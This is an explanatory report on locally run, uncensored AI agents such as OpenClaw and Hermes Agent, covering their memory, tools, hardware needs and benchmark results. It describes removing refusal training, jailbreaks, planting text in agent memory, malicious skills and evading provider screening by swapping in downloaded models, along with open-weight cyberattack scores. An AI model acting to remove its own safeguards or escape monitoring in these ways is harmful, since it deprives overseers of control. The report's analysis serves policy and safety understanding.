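# Locally run, uncensored AI agents with memory and tools: what they can do and why they worry regulators

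## What a locally run, uncensored AI agent is

A locally run, uncensored AI agent is software that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, using an AI model that its owner has downloaded and that rarely or never refuses requests. It also stores notes from one session for use in the next. No AI company runs the model for the user, so none can see requests, block them or close the user's account, which is a large part of why these agents worry regulators.

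Much of the work such a system can do is routine. In *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI*, Roumeliotis and Sapkota (2026) built a very similar system on a single server from two free programs. Ollama runs a downloaded language model, while OpenClaw gives the model its instructions and carries out the actions specified in its output. They gave the system office tasks, such as calculating the total cost from a three-row order file, or reading project notes and saving a three-bullet summary as a new file. They also told the agent that the project's alias was "LR", then asked for the alias in a new conversation, where the agent could get it only from its notes on disk.

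The two models they tried, from Alibaba and Google, were small, and everything ran on one machine without any outside AI service. Without OpenClaw, each model passed 7 of the 15 tasks. With tools they averaged 13.7 and 14.3, and with lasting memory as well, 14.0 and 14.7. The comparison is uneven because the bare model got only the name of a file it couldn't open, which by itself made it fail three tasks. Memory also made little difference to the totals. Even when the researchers wiped the notes before every task, the agents passed at least five in six of the tasks meant to test recall.

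That system had four of the five properties that define a locally run, uncensored AI agent. It was not uncensored, because Alibaba and Google had trained both models to refuse harmful requests and nobody had undone that training. An operator who swapped in an uncensored copy would probably not notice a difference on chores like these.

### A few basic terms

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one.

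Running a finished model is called inference. The model uses its weights to predict the next token from the tokens it has been given, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts. Inference requires only the model file and a suitable computer, so a private person who could not afford to develop a model can still run a downloaded one.

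The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can use at one time. The instructions, the conversation so far and any documents have to fit in it. Ordinary inference doesn't change the model's weights, so a conversation has no lasting effect on the model. The model can't use text that falls outside the window unless another program has stored it and puts it back.

### The five properties

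In this report, an agent is "locally run" only if the model, as well as the agent software, runs on hardware the operator controls, whether owned or rented, with no model provider in between. Writers on agents often use "local" more loosely. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a security study, describes OpenClaw as a "locally deployed personal AI agent" even though it uses a model like Claude or Gemini, which runs on its provider's servers. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, describe this arrangement as "cloud-mediated reasoning" combined with local execution.

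An agent that is locally run in the stricter sense doesn't send its requests to a model provider. Anthropic screens queries to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A downloaded model comes with no such screening, and nobody can revoke access to it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also requires the code, information about the training data, and legal terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model. When volunteers checked existing models against this definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The OECD's *Balancing innovation,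 transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer can open or restrict each component separately.

The step on that spectrum that matters most for control is the public release of the weights. Most other steps matter little, because a restrictive licence does not stop the file from running, and a modifier can change a model's behaviour without its original training data. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that before release, a developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, but afterwards it can do none of these things to the copies people hold. Hosting sites can still take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual malicious users, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else stored.

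Open-weight models are usually the ones people run locally, but providers can host them too. DeepSeek publishes its weights and also serves its models from its own computers, where it can monitor how people use them. A thief could also run a closed model locally after stealing its weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of that kind as of December 2025.

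The third property, uncensored, also describes the weights. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An uncensored model is one that somebody has altered or trained so that it rarely or never refuses. In a jailbreak, by contrast, a user finds a wording that gets a forbidden answer from a model whose refusal training is intact. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from May 2026, covers both. A jailbreak may work one day and fail the next, and if the model is hosted, the provider may detect the wording and block it. An altered model needs no special wording, and everyone who downloads the copy gets the same behaviour.

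The distinction probably matters more for agents than for chat. A model with intact refusals could stop at any step of a fifty-step job, so a jailbreak would have to keep working throughout.

Removing a model's refusals does not make it smarter or add to its knowledge, and using an uncensored model does not make someone a criminal. People complain that ordinary chatbots refuse innocuous requests, and NPR heard of legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in police simulations of terrorist attacks.

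The program around the model makes a system agentic. A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through several steps, and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". It might create files, do things on the web or delegate work to other agents.

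The program that makes this possible is called the harness, and the things it lets the model operate are called tools. The same file of weights can therefore serve as a chatbot or an agent. Gruber and Hilgert describe a loop in which the agent takes in input, chooses a strategy, uses a tool, observes the result and repeats. This loop takes time; in the test with office chores, a task took about 12 seconds through OpenClaw and about one second with the bare model.

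The line between a chatbot and an agent is blurry, since many chatbots now search the web or run small programs. A workable test is how many consequential steps the system can take before a person checks its work. A chatbot's user reads each answer and does the work by hand, but an agent can act without that person. OpenClaw can hold back risky actions until the operator approves them, but this does not limit what the operator can approve.

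Persistent memory is stored text or data that the harness loads into later sessions. A longer context window lets the model read more at once, but without persistent memory the next session still starts empty. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) distinguishes working memory, which holds intermediate reasoning, from short-term memory of recent conversations and long-term memory of lasting information such as the user's preferences. Only what survives the session counts as persistent. OpenClaw keeps this memory in plain text files and a small database, and loads some of those files into the context window at the start of every session.

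Memory lets an agent resume a goal days later without anyone explaining it again. A hosted chatbot's history is stored by its provider, but a local agent's history is stored on the operator's disk, where the operator can delete it. If the history is still there, an investigator who seizes the computer may learn a lot from it. Gruber and Hilgert recovered full histories of conversations and tool use from the machine running OpenClaw. But an investigator who only has a suspicion can't request the history from an AI company, because no such company holds it.

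### Hard cases

Four arrangements that people might loosely call local or uncensored AI show how much the combination matters.

| System | Locally run | Open-weight | Uncensored | Agent | Persistent memory | Who else can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw on a home computer, calling a hosted Claude model | Harness only | No | No | Yes | Yes | Anthropic |
| Uncensored chat model on a laptop, without tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Nobody |
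| Hospital's private deployment, refusals intact | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | Possibly | The hospital |
| Uncensored agent on a rented server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The server company, up to a point |

The first case is mostly not local. The files, tools and memory are on the operator's machine, but every request goes to Anthropic, along with whatever memory the harness has loaded into the context. Anthropic can screen everything it receives, and Claude can refuse requests. But the operator can get around these controls because the harness does not depend on Claude. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* lists several interchangeable models that OpenClaw can use, including DeepSeek's. If Anthropic closed the account, the operator would lose access to Claude but keep the tools and memory, and could connect them to a downloaded model that evening.

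An uncensored chat model run locally has lost its refusals and nobody monitors it, but without tools it can only produce text. Anyone who wants to do harm with that text still has to understand it, judge whether it is right and act on it. The worry is that the model will give users harmful information or encouragement. A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre told NPR it was jarring to see some altered models cheer a user on. Adding a harness to the same weights raises a different worry, because the model can then carry out tasks itself.

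The hospital has a good reason to avoid a provider, because patient records then never leave the building. Bengio and colleagues list this control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights. No AI company monitors the system, but the hospital does, since it has administrators and legal duties, and it can keep logs. The model's refusals remain in place as long as the hospital doesn't change the weights. Any rule aimed at "AI running without a provider" would also cover this deployment, which is a reason to use the phrase carefully.

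Only the rented server fully fits the category. It counts as local even if the machine is in another country, because the operator controls what runs on it and no model provider is involved. Gruber and Hilgert note that people commonly run OpenClaw on cloud machines. The server company is still a third party that normally has a customer on file and can switch the machine off. But it would not ordinarily read what the customer asks the model, so it knows less about how the agent is used than Anthropic does in the first case.

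Much of the public evidence concerns systems with only some of the five properties. Security studies of OpenClaw often use hosted models, and the office-chore experiment used unaltered models. Reporting on uncensored models is largely about chat, and the international reviews mostly discuss open weights in general. A failure in an OpenClaw agent that runs on Claude provides evidence about harnesses and memory, but little about what happens once refusals are gone. Every finding therefore needs a label listing which of the properties the tested system had.

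### How the pieces came together

The parts of a locally run, uncensored agent became available separately. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and within about a week a copy had leaked to the public. Meta released Llama 2 as an open download in July, with a version for chat, and uncensored variants of downloadable models were circulating the same year. Early agents used hosted models instead. Auto-GPT, a program from March 2023 that ran a model in a loop to pursue a goal, relied on OpenAI's hosted GPT-4 and often got stuck. At that stage the models people could run at home were far weaker than the best hosted ones, which themselves made poor agents.

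Open-weight models caught up considerably with closed ones in 2025. DeepSeek's R1, released that January, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and in August OpenAI published its first open-weight models since 2019. The Singapore document (Bengio et al., July 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

The harness that ordinary people installed was OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. By early March 2026, about 247,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) dates the mainstream adoption of persistent personal agents to those months and lists offshoots that appeared within weeks, including PicoClaw for small devices and IronClaw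 for tighter security. That March, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers in government agencies and state-run enterprises. They were concerned about security problems such as leaked or deleted data, which an agent can cause even when its refusals haven't been removed.

Uncensored models became much easier to get over the same period, as NPR reported in May. The debate over open weights intensified in the autumn. In late September, according to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it.

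## How the model, the tools and the memory work together

A language model only produces text. When an agent renames a file or sends a message, the model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call, and the harness performs the action. The tool call names a tool, such as the command line, and supplies the details, such as the exact command to run.

### The agent loop

OpenClaw handles every request with the same cycle, which its documentation describes in detail on the *Agent loop* page. Other agents use some version of this cycle.

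1. The harness receives a message and finds the conversation it belongs to.
2. It assembles the context from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some of the memory files, the conversation so far and the new message.
3. The model processes this context and writes either an answer or a tool call.
4. If the model has written a tool call, the harness checks that the details have the right form and then carries it out.
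5. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model runs again.
6. When the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call, the harness delivers it and saves a record of the run.

Suppose someone asks how many PDF files are in a tax folder. On its first pass, the model writes a command to list the folder. The harness runs it and adds the 23 file names to the context. On the second pass, the model writes "23" and the cycle ends. The model retains nothing between passes, so the harness has to supply the question and the instructions again along with the list.

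An error message goes back into the context just as a successful result does, so the model can try something else. Long tasks depend on this. If every step had a 99% chance of success and the agent never noticed a mistake, it would finish a fifty-step task correctly only about 60% of the time.

Retrying is risky when an action may have partly succeeded, since an email may have been sent despite an error. If a model service rejects a malformed tool call before anything runs, OpenClaw can let the model continue once, but not if an earlier failed action might have had an effect.

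Some models have trouble with the tool-call format and print a call as part of an ordinary reply. OpenClaw doesn't execute such text. It can ask the model to make the call properly, and it reports a failure if the model prints the text again. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, the September version's guided setup for local models checks that the chosen model can use tools.

A run can also end without any sign that a tool failed. According to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), OpenClaw version 2026.11.3, released on 10 November, reports failed tools to the user in cases where the program used to stop quietly and count the run as successful. Before this change, an operator could have assumed that the job was done.

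### OpenClaw's parts

OpenClaw changes so quickly that the date of any description matters. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counted over 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in version 2.0, which came out on 30 August 2026. That was roughly half of all those the project had ever merged. Security studies from the spring therefore examined a rather different program from the one people install now.

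The basic layout has stayed the same. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a gateway, a runtime that carries out the agent loop, tools, skills, and stored sessions. The gateway is a program that runs continuously on the operator's machine and connects the agent to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and Slack. An operator on a train can therefore send instructions by phone to a computer at home.

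Each app has its own message format, so the gateway converts every message to a common one and transcribes voice notes before the model runs. It also handles the messages in a conversation one at a time, because two runs at once could produce conflicting actions, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* points out.

The choice of app affects who else can see what the agent is doing. When an operator runs the model at home but gives it instructions through Slack, no model provider is involved, but a copy of the conversation remains on Slack's servers.

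The tools give the agent access to files, the command line, a web browser and messaging. The command line is the broadest of these, because the agent can use it to start almost any program on the computer. If the operator has logged in to a shop or email account in the browser, the agent may be able to act in that account without a password.

OpenClaw can confine the agent's work to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and programs the agent can reach. The sandbox is off by default, according to OpenClaw's own comparison with a rival program. Unless the operator turns it on, the agent's commands run directly on the machine.

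A skill is a folder containing a text file with instructions for a particular kind of job, sometimes with supporting code. It might explain how to produce a monthly report from an accounting program. Installing a skill gives the model instructions to follow when that job comes up, without retraining it. People install many skills written by strangers, and some of these skills are malicious.

The gateway also contains a scheduler, which stores jobs, wakes the agent at set times and can send the output to a chat, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*. A new installation starts with one job, a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes. The operator can restrict a job to certain hours, and the model can end a run without sending anything if there is nothing to report. An "always-on" agent therefore works in a series of short runs, and the model is idle between them.

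Earlier versions kept the instructions for these checks in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`, which gave the study *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* its name. OpenClaw's upgrade guide, *Heartbeat migration*, covers the switch to ordinary scheduled jobs. Each job now has its own schedule and prompt, and a small private notepad that carries over between runs.

### How memory works

OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". Most of what it saves is plain text that the operator can open and edit.

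| File | What it holds | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| `USER.md` | The operator's preferences, written as instructions | At the start of a session |
| `MEMORY.md` | Lasting facts and decisions | At the start of a session, up to a size limit |
| Daily notes | Details of each day's work | Today's and yesterday's when the operator starts a fresh session; older ones through a search |
| `DREAMS.md` | A log of how the program has reorganised its memory | It is there for the operator to review |

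The simplest way to create a memory is to ask for one. If the operator writes "remember that I prefer short summaries", the model makes a tool call that adds a line to the appropriate file. OpenClaw's standing instructions also encourage the model to record lasting facts as it works, without being asked.

The harness prompts the model to take notes again when the context window is nearly full. Suppose the instructions and memory files take up 10,000 tokens, and each tool call adds 2,000 with its result. A model with a 64,000-token window would run out of room after 27 calls. Before that happens, the harness runs the model once in the background with a reminder to save anything important. During this run, the model can add to that day's note but can't rewrite what is already there. The harness then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step that OpenClaw's developers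 call compaction.

The daily notes pile up, so a scheduled job that the developers call "dreaming" picks out which facts to keep long term. It scores them partly by how often searches have turned them up and how varied those searches were. Those that pass go into `MEMORY.md`. The model can also merge a new fact with an old one or replace the old one. Material that OpenClaw has recorded as coming from an untrusted source is not eligible.

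To retrieve an older note, the model makes a search call. OpenClaw searches both by keyword, which suits invoice numbers and names, and by meaning, which can find a note about a "boiler repair" when the query was "heating problem". To compare meanings, a second model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

OpenClaw uses OpenAI's embeddings by default, so an operator could run the main model at home and still send passages from the agent's notes to OpenAI. To avoid this, the operator must choose a local embedding program or do without comparing passages by meaning. A backup model can also expose the notes. If the local model fails and the operator has set a hosted model as the fallback, the hosted model receives the context, including any memory in it.

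Memory lets an agent continue a project over weeks, because it can look up what it has already done, and apply a preference that the operator mentioned only once. The agent can also reuse a solution. Jin and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks an agent to compare several image-recognition methods on the researcher's own data. The agent prepares the data and scripts once, then refines them in later sessions instead of starting again.

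It is hard to say how much memory improves results. It barely changed the scores on Roumeliotis and Sapkota's office chores, but most of those chores didn't depend on anything from an earlier session. A better test could give the same agent a job lasting days or weeks, with and without its notes, and count the mistakes, repeated questions and hours of human help.

Because the notes are text, other models and even other harnesses can use them. OpenClaw can import memory files from Hermes Agent and from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A new model might use the notes less well than the one that wrote them.

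### Hermes Agent and learning from experience

Hermes Agent, which the New York AI lab Nous Research launched in February 2026, has the same basic design as OpenClaw. It can run on a home computer or a rented server, and people can talk to it through more than 15 messaging services. Its main selling point is what Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* calls a "closed learning loop". After a complex task, the agent can write a skill that records how it did the job, then revise that skill when using it again. It also searches past conversations, summarises what it finds and builds up a description of the user.

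Suppose the agent takes twenty steps to extract tables from a badly scanned document, trying two programs that fail before finding a third that works. If it saves a skill that names the third program and its settings, the next attempt might take only five steps. In ordinary use, this self-improvement changes the stored text but not the model's weights. It can make an agent faster and more consistent at jobs it has done before, but it can't give a weak model the reasoning ability of a stronger one.

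If the agent wrongly concludes that a job succeeded, it may save the faulty steps as a skill and follow them every time it does that job. By default, Hermes Agent also writes to its memory without asking, although the operator can require approval.

A memory that the operator deletes from Hermes Agent may come back. The built-in store keeps no record of the deletion, so the agent could later learn the same fact and save it again. OpenClaw, a direct competitor, records which session a memory came from and which sessions the operator has told it to forget. This account comes from OpenClaw's reviewers, who inferred the problem from Hermes Agent's code in August and didn't reproduce it in use.

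The two programs also handle scheduled work a little differently. A scheduled job in Hermes Agent starts a fresh session without the current chat's context, so Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* advises users to put everything the agent needs into the prompt. For work that depends on the conversation, Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a recurring instruction that runs in the same chat. OpenClaw lets the operator choose between fresh and shared context for each job.

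Hermes Agent has become a serious rival to OpenClaw. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reported that it had overtaken OpenClaw in daily token use through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That is a poor measure of how many people run either program locally, because requests to a model on the operator's own hardware don't go through OpenRouter. Some users also complain that Hermes Agent uses more tokens for the same work, which would raise its ranking.

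The difference in learning between OpenClaw and Hermes Agent has narrowed too. In *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent*, a comparison from September, Shrijal (2026) noted that OpenClaw had added its own automatic skill learning. Findings about skills that agents write for themselves may soon apply to most personal agents, whichever harness they use.

### A household's invoices

Suppose a family runs OpenClaw with a downloaded model on a home computer. Bills arrive as PDFs in a shared folder. The agent can use files, the command line and a chat app, but it has no access to the family's bank.

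On Monday a parent writes, "Put the bills in the folder into a spreadsheet and tell me what's due this week." The model first calls a tool to list the folder's 12 files. It then runs a program that extracts the text from each one. The program returns nothing for one bill because it is a photograph, so the model tries a text-recognition program and gets the amount.

Another bill, from a plumber, has an unfamiliar address. The model sends the parent a question about it, and the parent replies that it is for the grandmother's flat and that those bills belong on a separate sheet. The model fills in the spreadsheet, moves the 12 files to a folder for finished work and lists the three bills due that week. It saves the rule about the grandmother's flat as a preference and records the trouble with the photograph in Monday's note. The parent then asks it to check the folder every evening at six, and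 the agent creates a scheduled job that starts with a fresh context each time.

| When | What starts the run | What is in the context | What changes on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The parent's message | Standing instructions, empty memory files, the conversation | The spreadsheet, one preference, Monday's note, a scheduled job |
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | The scheduled job | Standing instructions, the preference, the job's prompt and notepad | Two new rows, the job's notepad |
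| Wednesday, 6 p.m. | The scheduled job | The same, with the updated notepad | Almost nothing |
| Thursday | A question in a new conversation | Standing instructions, the preference, recent notes, then Monday's note after a search | A new entry in long-term memory |
| Three weeks later, 6 p.m. | The scheduled job | Standing instructions, the preference, the entry from Thursday, the job's prompt and notepad | A corrected row, an updated memory entry |

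Tuesday's run has no access to Monday's conversation, but the model can still handle the two new bills. One is for the grandmother's flat, and the model uses the saved preference to put it on the right sheet. The other is an electricity bill for twice the previous amount. The model finds the earlier figure in the spreadsheet and messages the parent about the difference. On Wednesday there are no new bills, so it sends nothing.

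On Thursday the parent asks which bill was hard to read. Monday's note is now too old to load automatically, so the model searches for it. The parent adds that the electricity company has admitted a meter error, and that the bill shouldn't count as due until a corrected one arrives. OpenClaw recommends that a note like this record both the fact and the condition under which it stops applying. So the model writes "leave the electricity bill off the list until the corrected bill arrives", which is more useful later than "electricity bill disputed".

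The corrected bill appears three weeks later. Nobody has mentioned the dispute since, but it is recorded in long-term memory, so the model matches the two bills, replaces the amount and marks the dispute as over. By then the agent may also have written a skill for the whole routine, including the text-recognition program for photographs.

### What memory gets wrong

Memory can also make an agent repeat its mistakes. Suppose the same household's agent misreads 4 December on a water bill as 12 April, then records that the water company writes the month first. Without memory, the mistake would affect only one row in a spreadsheet, but now the agent applies the rule to every later water bill, and the family may not notice until a payment is late. Jin and colleagues warn that an error in stored state can affect later work in other conversations and for other users. OpenClaw's background note-taking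 doesn't correct errors already in the notes.

A note can also become outdated. If the family pays for its internet by direct debit, the agent may record that the bill needs no action. If the family later cancels the direct debit, the note stays the same unless someone tells the agent or it comes across evidence of the change. The dreaming job can replace an old fact with a newer one only if the newer one is in the notes.

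The agent loses detail at several points. A summary of a long conversation might keep the fact that the family disputed a bill but drop the name of the person they spoke to. The harness reminds the model to save important facts before the summary, but the model may miss facts that matter later. If the saving step fails, the harness continues with the summary anyway. When `MEMORY.md` grows beyond its limit, OpenClaw puts only a shortened copy into the context. The full file is still on disk, but nothing may prompt the model to read the missing part.

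Loading more text would solve some of these problems and make others worse. Every note in the context takes up room that the current task could use, and old notes may distract the model from the new message. So OpenClaw keeps the files it always loads short, and the model has to search for the rest. But a search can miss the right note, or the model may never search at all.

An instruction in memory is also weaker than a technical restriction. If the family writes "never pay a bill without asking", the model will probably comply, but the note doesn't stop the harness from carrying out a payment. OpenClaw directs operators to its approval settings and sandbox for firm limits. In this household, the lack of bank access reliably prevents payments. The difference between an instruction and a restriction matters more when an outsider can plant text in the agent's memory through a web page or an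 email.

### Taking the parts away

Without tools, the model could still explain an electricity bill or draft a complaint about it. But the parent would have to paste in the text of each bill, copy the answers into the spreadsheet and move the files by hand. The agent would also lose most of its memory, because the model uses tools to write and search its notes. The harness could still load a file of preferences, but the parent would have to keep it up to date. A scheduled run could do little more than remind the parent to check the folder.

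If the family keeps the tools and the schedule but turns off memory, including the job's notepad, the agent can still use the spreadsheet and the folder of finished bills to see which bills it has handled and what the last electricity bill cost. But it would either have to ask about the grandmother's flat again or put the bill on the wrong sheet. It would also list the disputed bill as due and have to work out again how to read a photograph. The parent could avoid some of this by writing all the rules into the job's prompt, which amounts to maintaining the memory by hand.

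Without the schedule, the agent would still have its notes and could sort the bills just as well whenever the parent asked, but the doubled electricity bill would sit in the folder until somebody thought to message the agent. Scheduling is also the easiest part to replace, since ordinary operating systems can start a program at a set time. Yet it has a large effect on supervision. A person starts every unscheduled run and is probably waiting for the answer, while the six o'clock job starts whether or not anyone is at home and, if it finds nothing to report, leaves no message to show that it ran.

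## What freely available models can do, and what it takes to run them

The family with the invoices could run a small open-weight model at home, but not one of the strongest, which need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. A typical home computer has 16 or 32. Most published tests cover the strongest models, so they show what somebody could do with a rented server or an expensive workstation and give only a rough idea of what a model on a laptop could do.

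### Fitting a model into memory

A computer has to hold a model's weights, or parameters, in memory while the model runs. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation, shrinks the file to a half or a quarter of its size. It usually reduces accuracy only a little at 8 bits and somewhat more at 4.

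| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| GLM-5.3, lower figure | 320 billion | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB |
| GLM-5.3, higher figure | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 550 GB |

GLM-5.3 has two rows because accounts of its size conflict. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 320 billion parameters, but a figure of 753 billion also circulates. A long context window can add many gigabytes to the memory needed.

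A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on a single graphics card with 24 GB. For GLM-5.3 at the higher figure, an operator would need a machine like the desktop computer Apple began selling in 2025, with up to 512 GB of memory, for around $10,000. The operator could instead rent data-centre processors by the hour. Six Nvidia H200s, with 141 GB each, could hold the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3.

### Speed and cost

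To write one token, the computer has to read from memory every weight that the model uses for that token. The memory's speed divided by the total size of those weights is therefore the most tokens it can write per second. If a 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight uses all its weights, the computer has to read 15 GB for each token. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB a second could write at most about 67 tokens a second. Ordinary computer memory, at around 100 GB a second, would allow fewer than 7.

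Most of the largest open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, links to an entry for Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December, that lists 1.1 trillion parameters with 55 billion active. The whole model still has to be in memory, because the next token may need a different part of it. But at 4 bits per parameter, the computer reads only 27.5 GB for each token, where it would read 550 GB if every parameter were active. With memory that reads 800 GB a second, that raises the maximum speed from about 1.5 tokens a second to 29.

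At 29 tokens a second, a machine could write about 2.5 million tokens a day. Agents read far more than they write because the harness resends the context on every pass, but a computer can process many input tokens at once and often reuse its earlier computation on them. A job that takes an hour on a provider's servers might still take all night at home. That delay would be annoying in a chat, but it may not matter to an operator who leaves an agent running while they sleep.

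A model that is free to download still costs money to run locally. A workstation drawing 400 watts around the clock uses a few dollars' worth of electricity a day, on top of the purchase price. Renting eight processors at $3 an hour each would cost $576 a day, whether or not the agent is busy. A provider can spread that expense over many customers, so a hosted copy of the same open-weight model is often cheaper per token. People who run large models themselves are mostly paying for privacy and control.

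### What a home computer can manage

In Roumeliotis and Sapkota's tests of office chores, small models passed about 14 of 15 tasks once they had a harness, so modest hardware is enough for simple file work. There is little evidence on how small models handle harder jobs, because the government institutes choose to test models that might be the best available.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025 with about a trillion parameters, and listed the results beside those of gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released that August. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters and needs roughly 60 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. A well-equipped home machine can provide that much.

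| Test | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 42.6 | 56.2 |
| Exploiting known security flaws (CVE-Bench) | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Security puzzles (Cybench) | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 85.5 | 89.3 |

The smaller model was well behind on software repairs and ahead on the security puzzles. The two models came from different companies and differed in training method as well as size. The comparison is also a year old, and both small and large models have improved since. It suggests that a model small enough to run at home can come close to a larger one on some tasks and fall far short on others, but we can't infer from it how far today's small models trail Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current open-weight leader.

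Small differences in reliability add up over a long job. For an agent that never catches its mistakes, a drop from 99% to 95% success per step cuts the chance of finishing a fifty-step task from about 60% to 8%. A small model that does nearly as well as a large one in a short test may therefore be much worse as an agent.

Scores for single models can understate the capabilities available to an operator, who can use more than one model. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested two large open-weight models on ten security scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 on its own, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two together could do more than GLM-5.1 alone.

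### Coding, science and biology

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a wider range of work than most tests of open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and ran it on rented cloud servers at 8 bits, apparently the precision that Z.ai itself uses. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that rounding to 8 bits had not significantly reduced the model's performance. The model was locally run in the strict sense, but it was not uncensored because it still had its refusal training.

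| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Olympiad science problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
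| School competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 matched the hosted models on the maths test, where nearly every model gets almost full marks. It got about half GPT-5.5's score on PortBench, a test in which a model receives a working command-line program and has to rebuild it in a different programming language. CAISI then runs hidden checks on the result.

PortBench is also the only test in the table that CAISI has kept private. Models' training data may include the problems in public tests, or close copies of them. Z.ai used standard public tests to place GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. PortBench is probably the better guide for someone who wants an agent to build software, because it involves a long task that can't have been in the model's training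 data.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. KrASIA, a business news outlet, said the new model made progress in a narrower set of abilities, mainly coding and security, and did not put Z.ai ahead of Anthropic or OpenAI more broadly.

There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't measure the model's knowledge. The science tests in the table include some biology, but a model can answer exam questions well without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work. The cyber results don't show whether a model can do that either.

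### Attacks on simulated networks

Researchers have tested open-weight models most thoroughly on cybersecurity. The main British evidence is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways.

It first gave them 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular security skill. A data analyst with little security knowledge could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for more than ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best hosted models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

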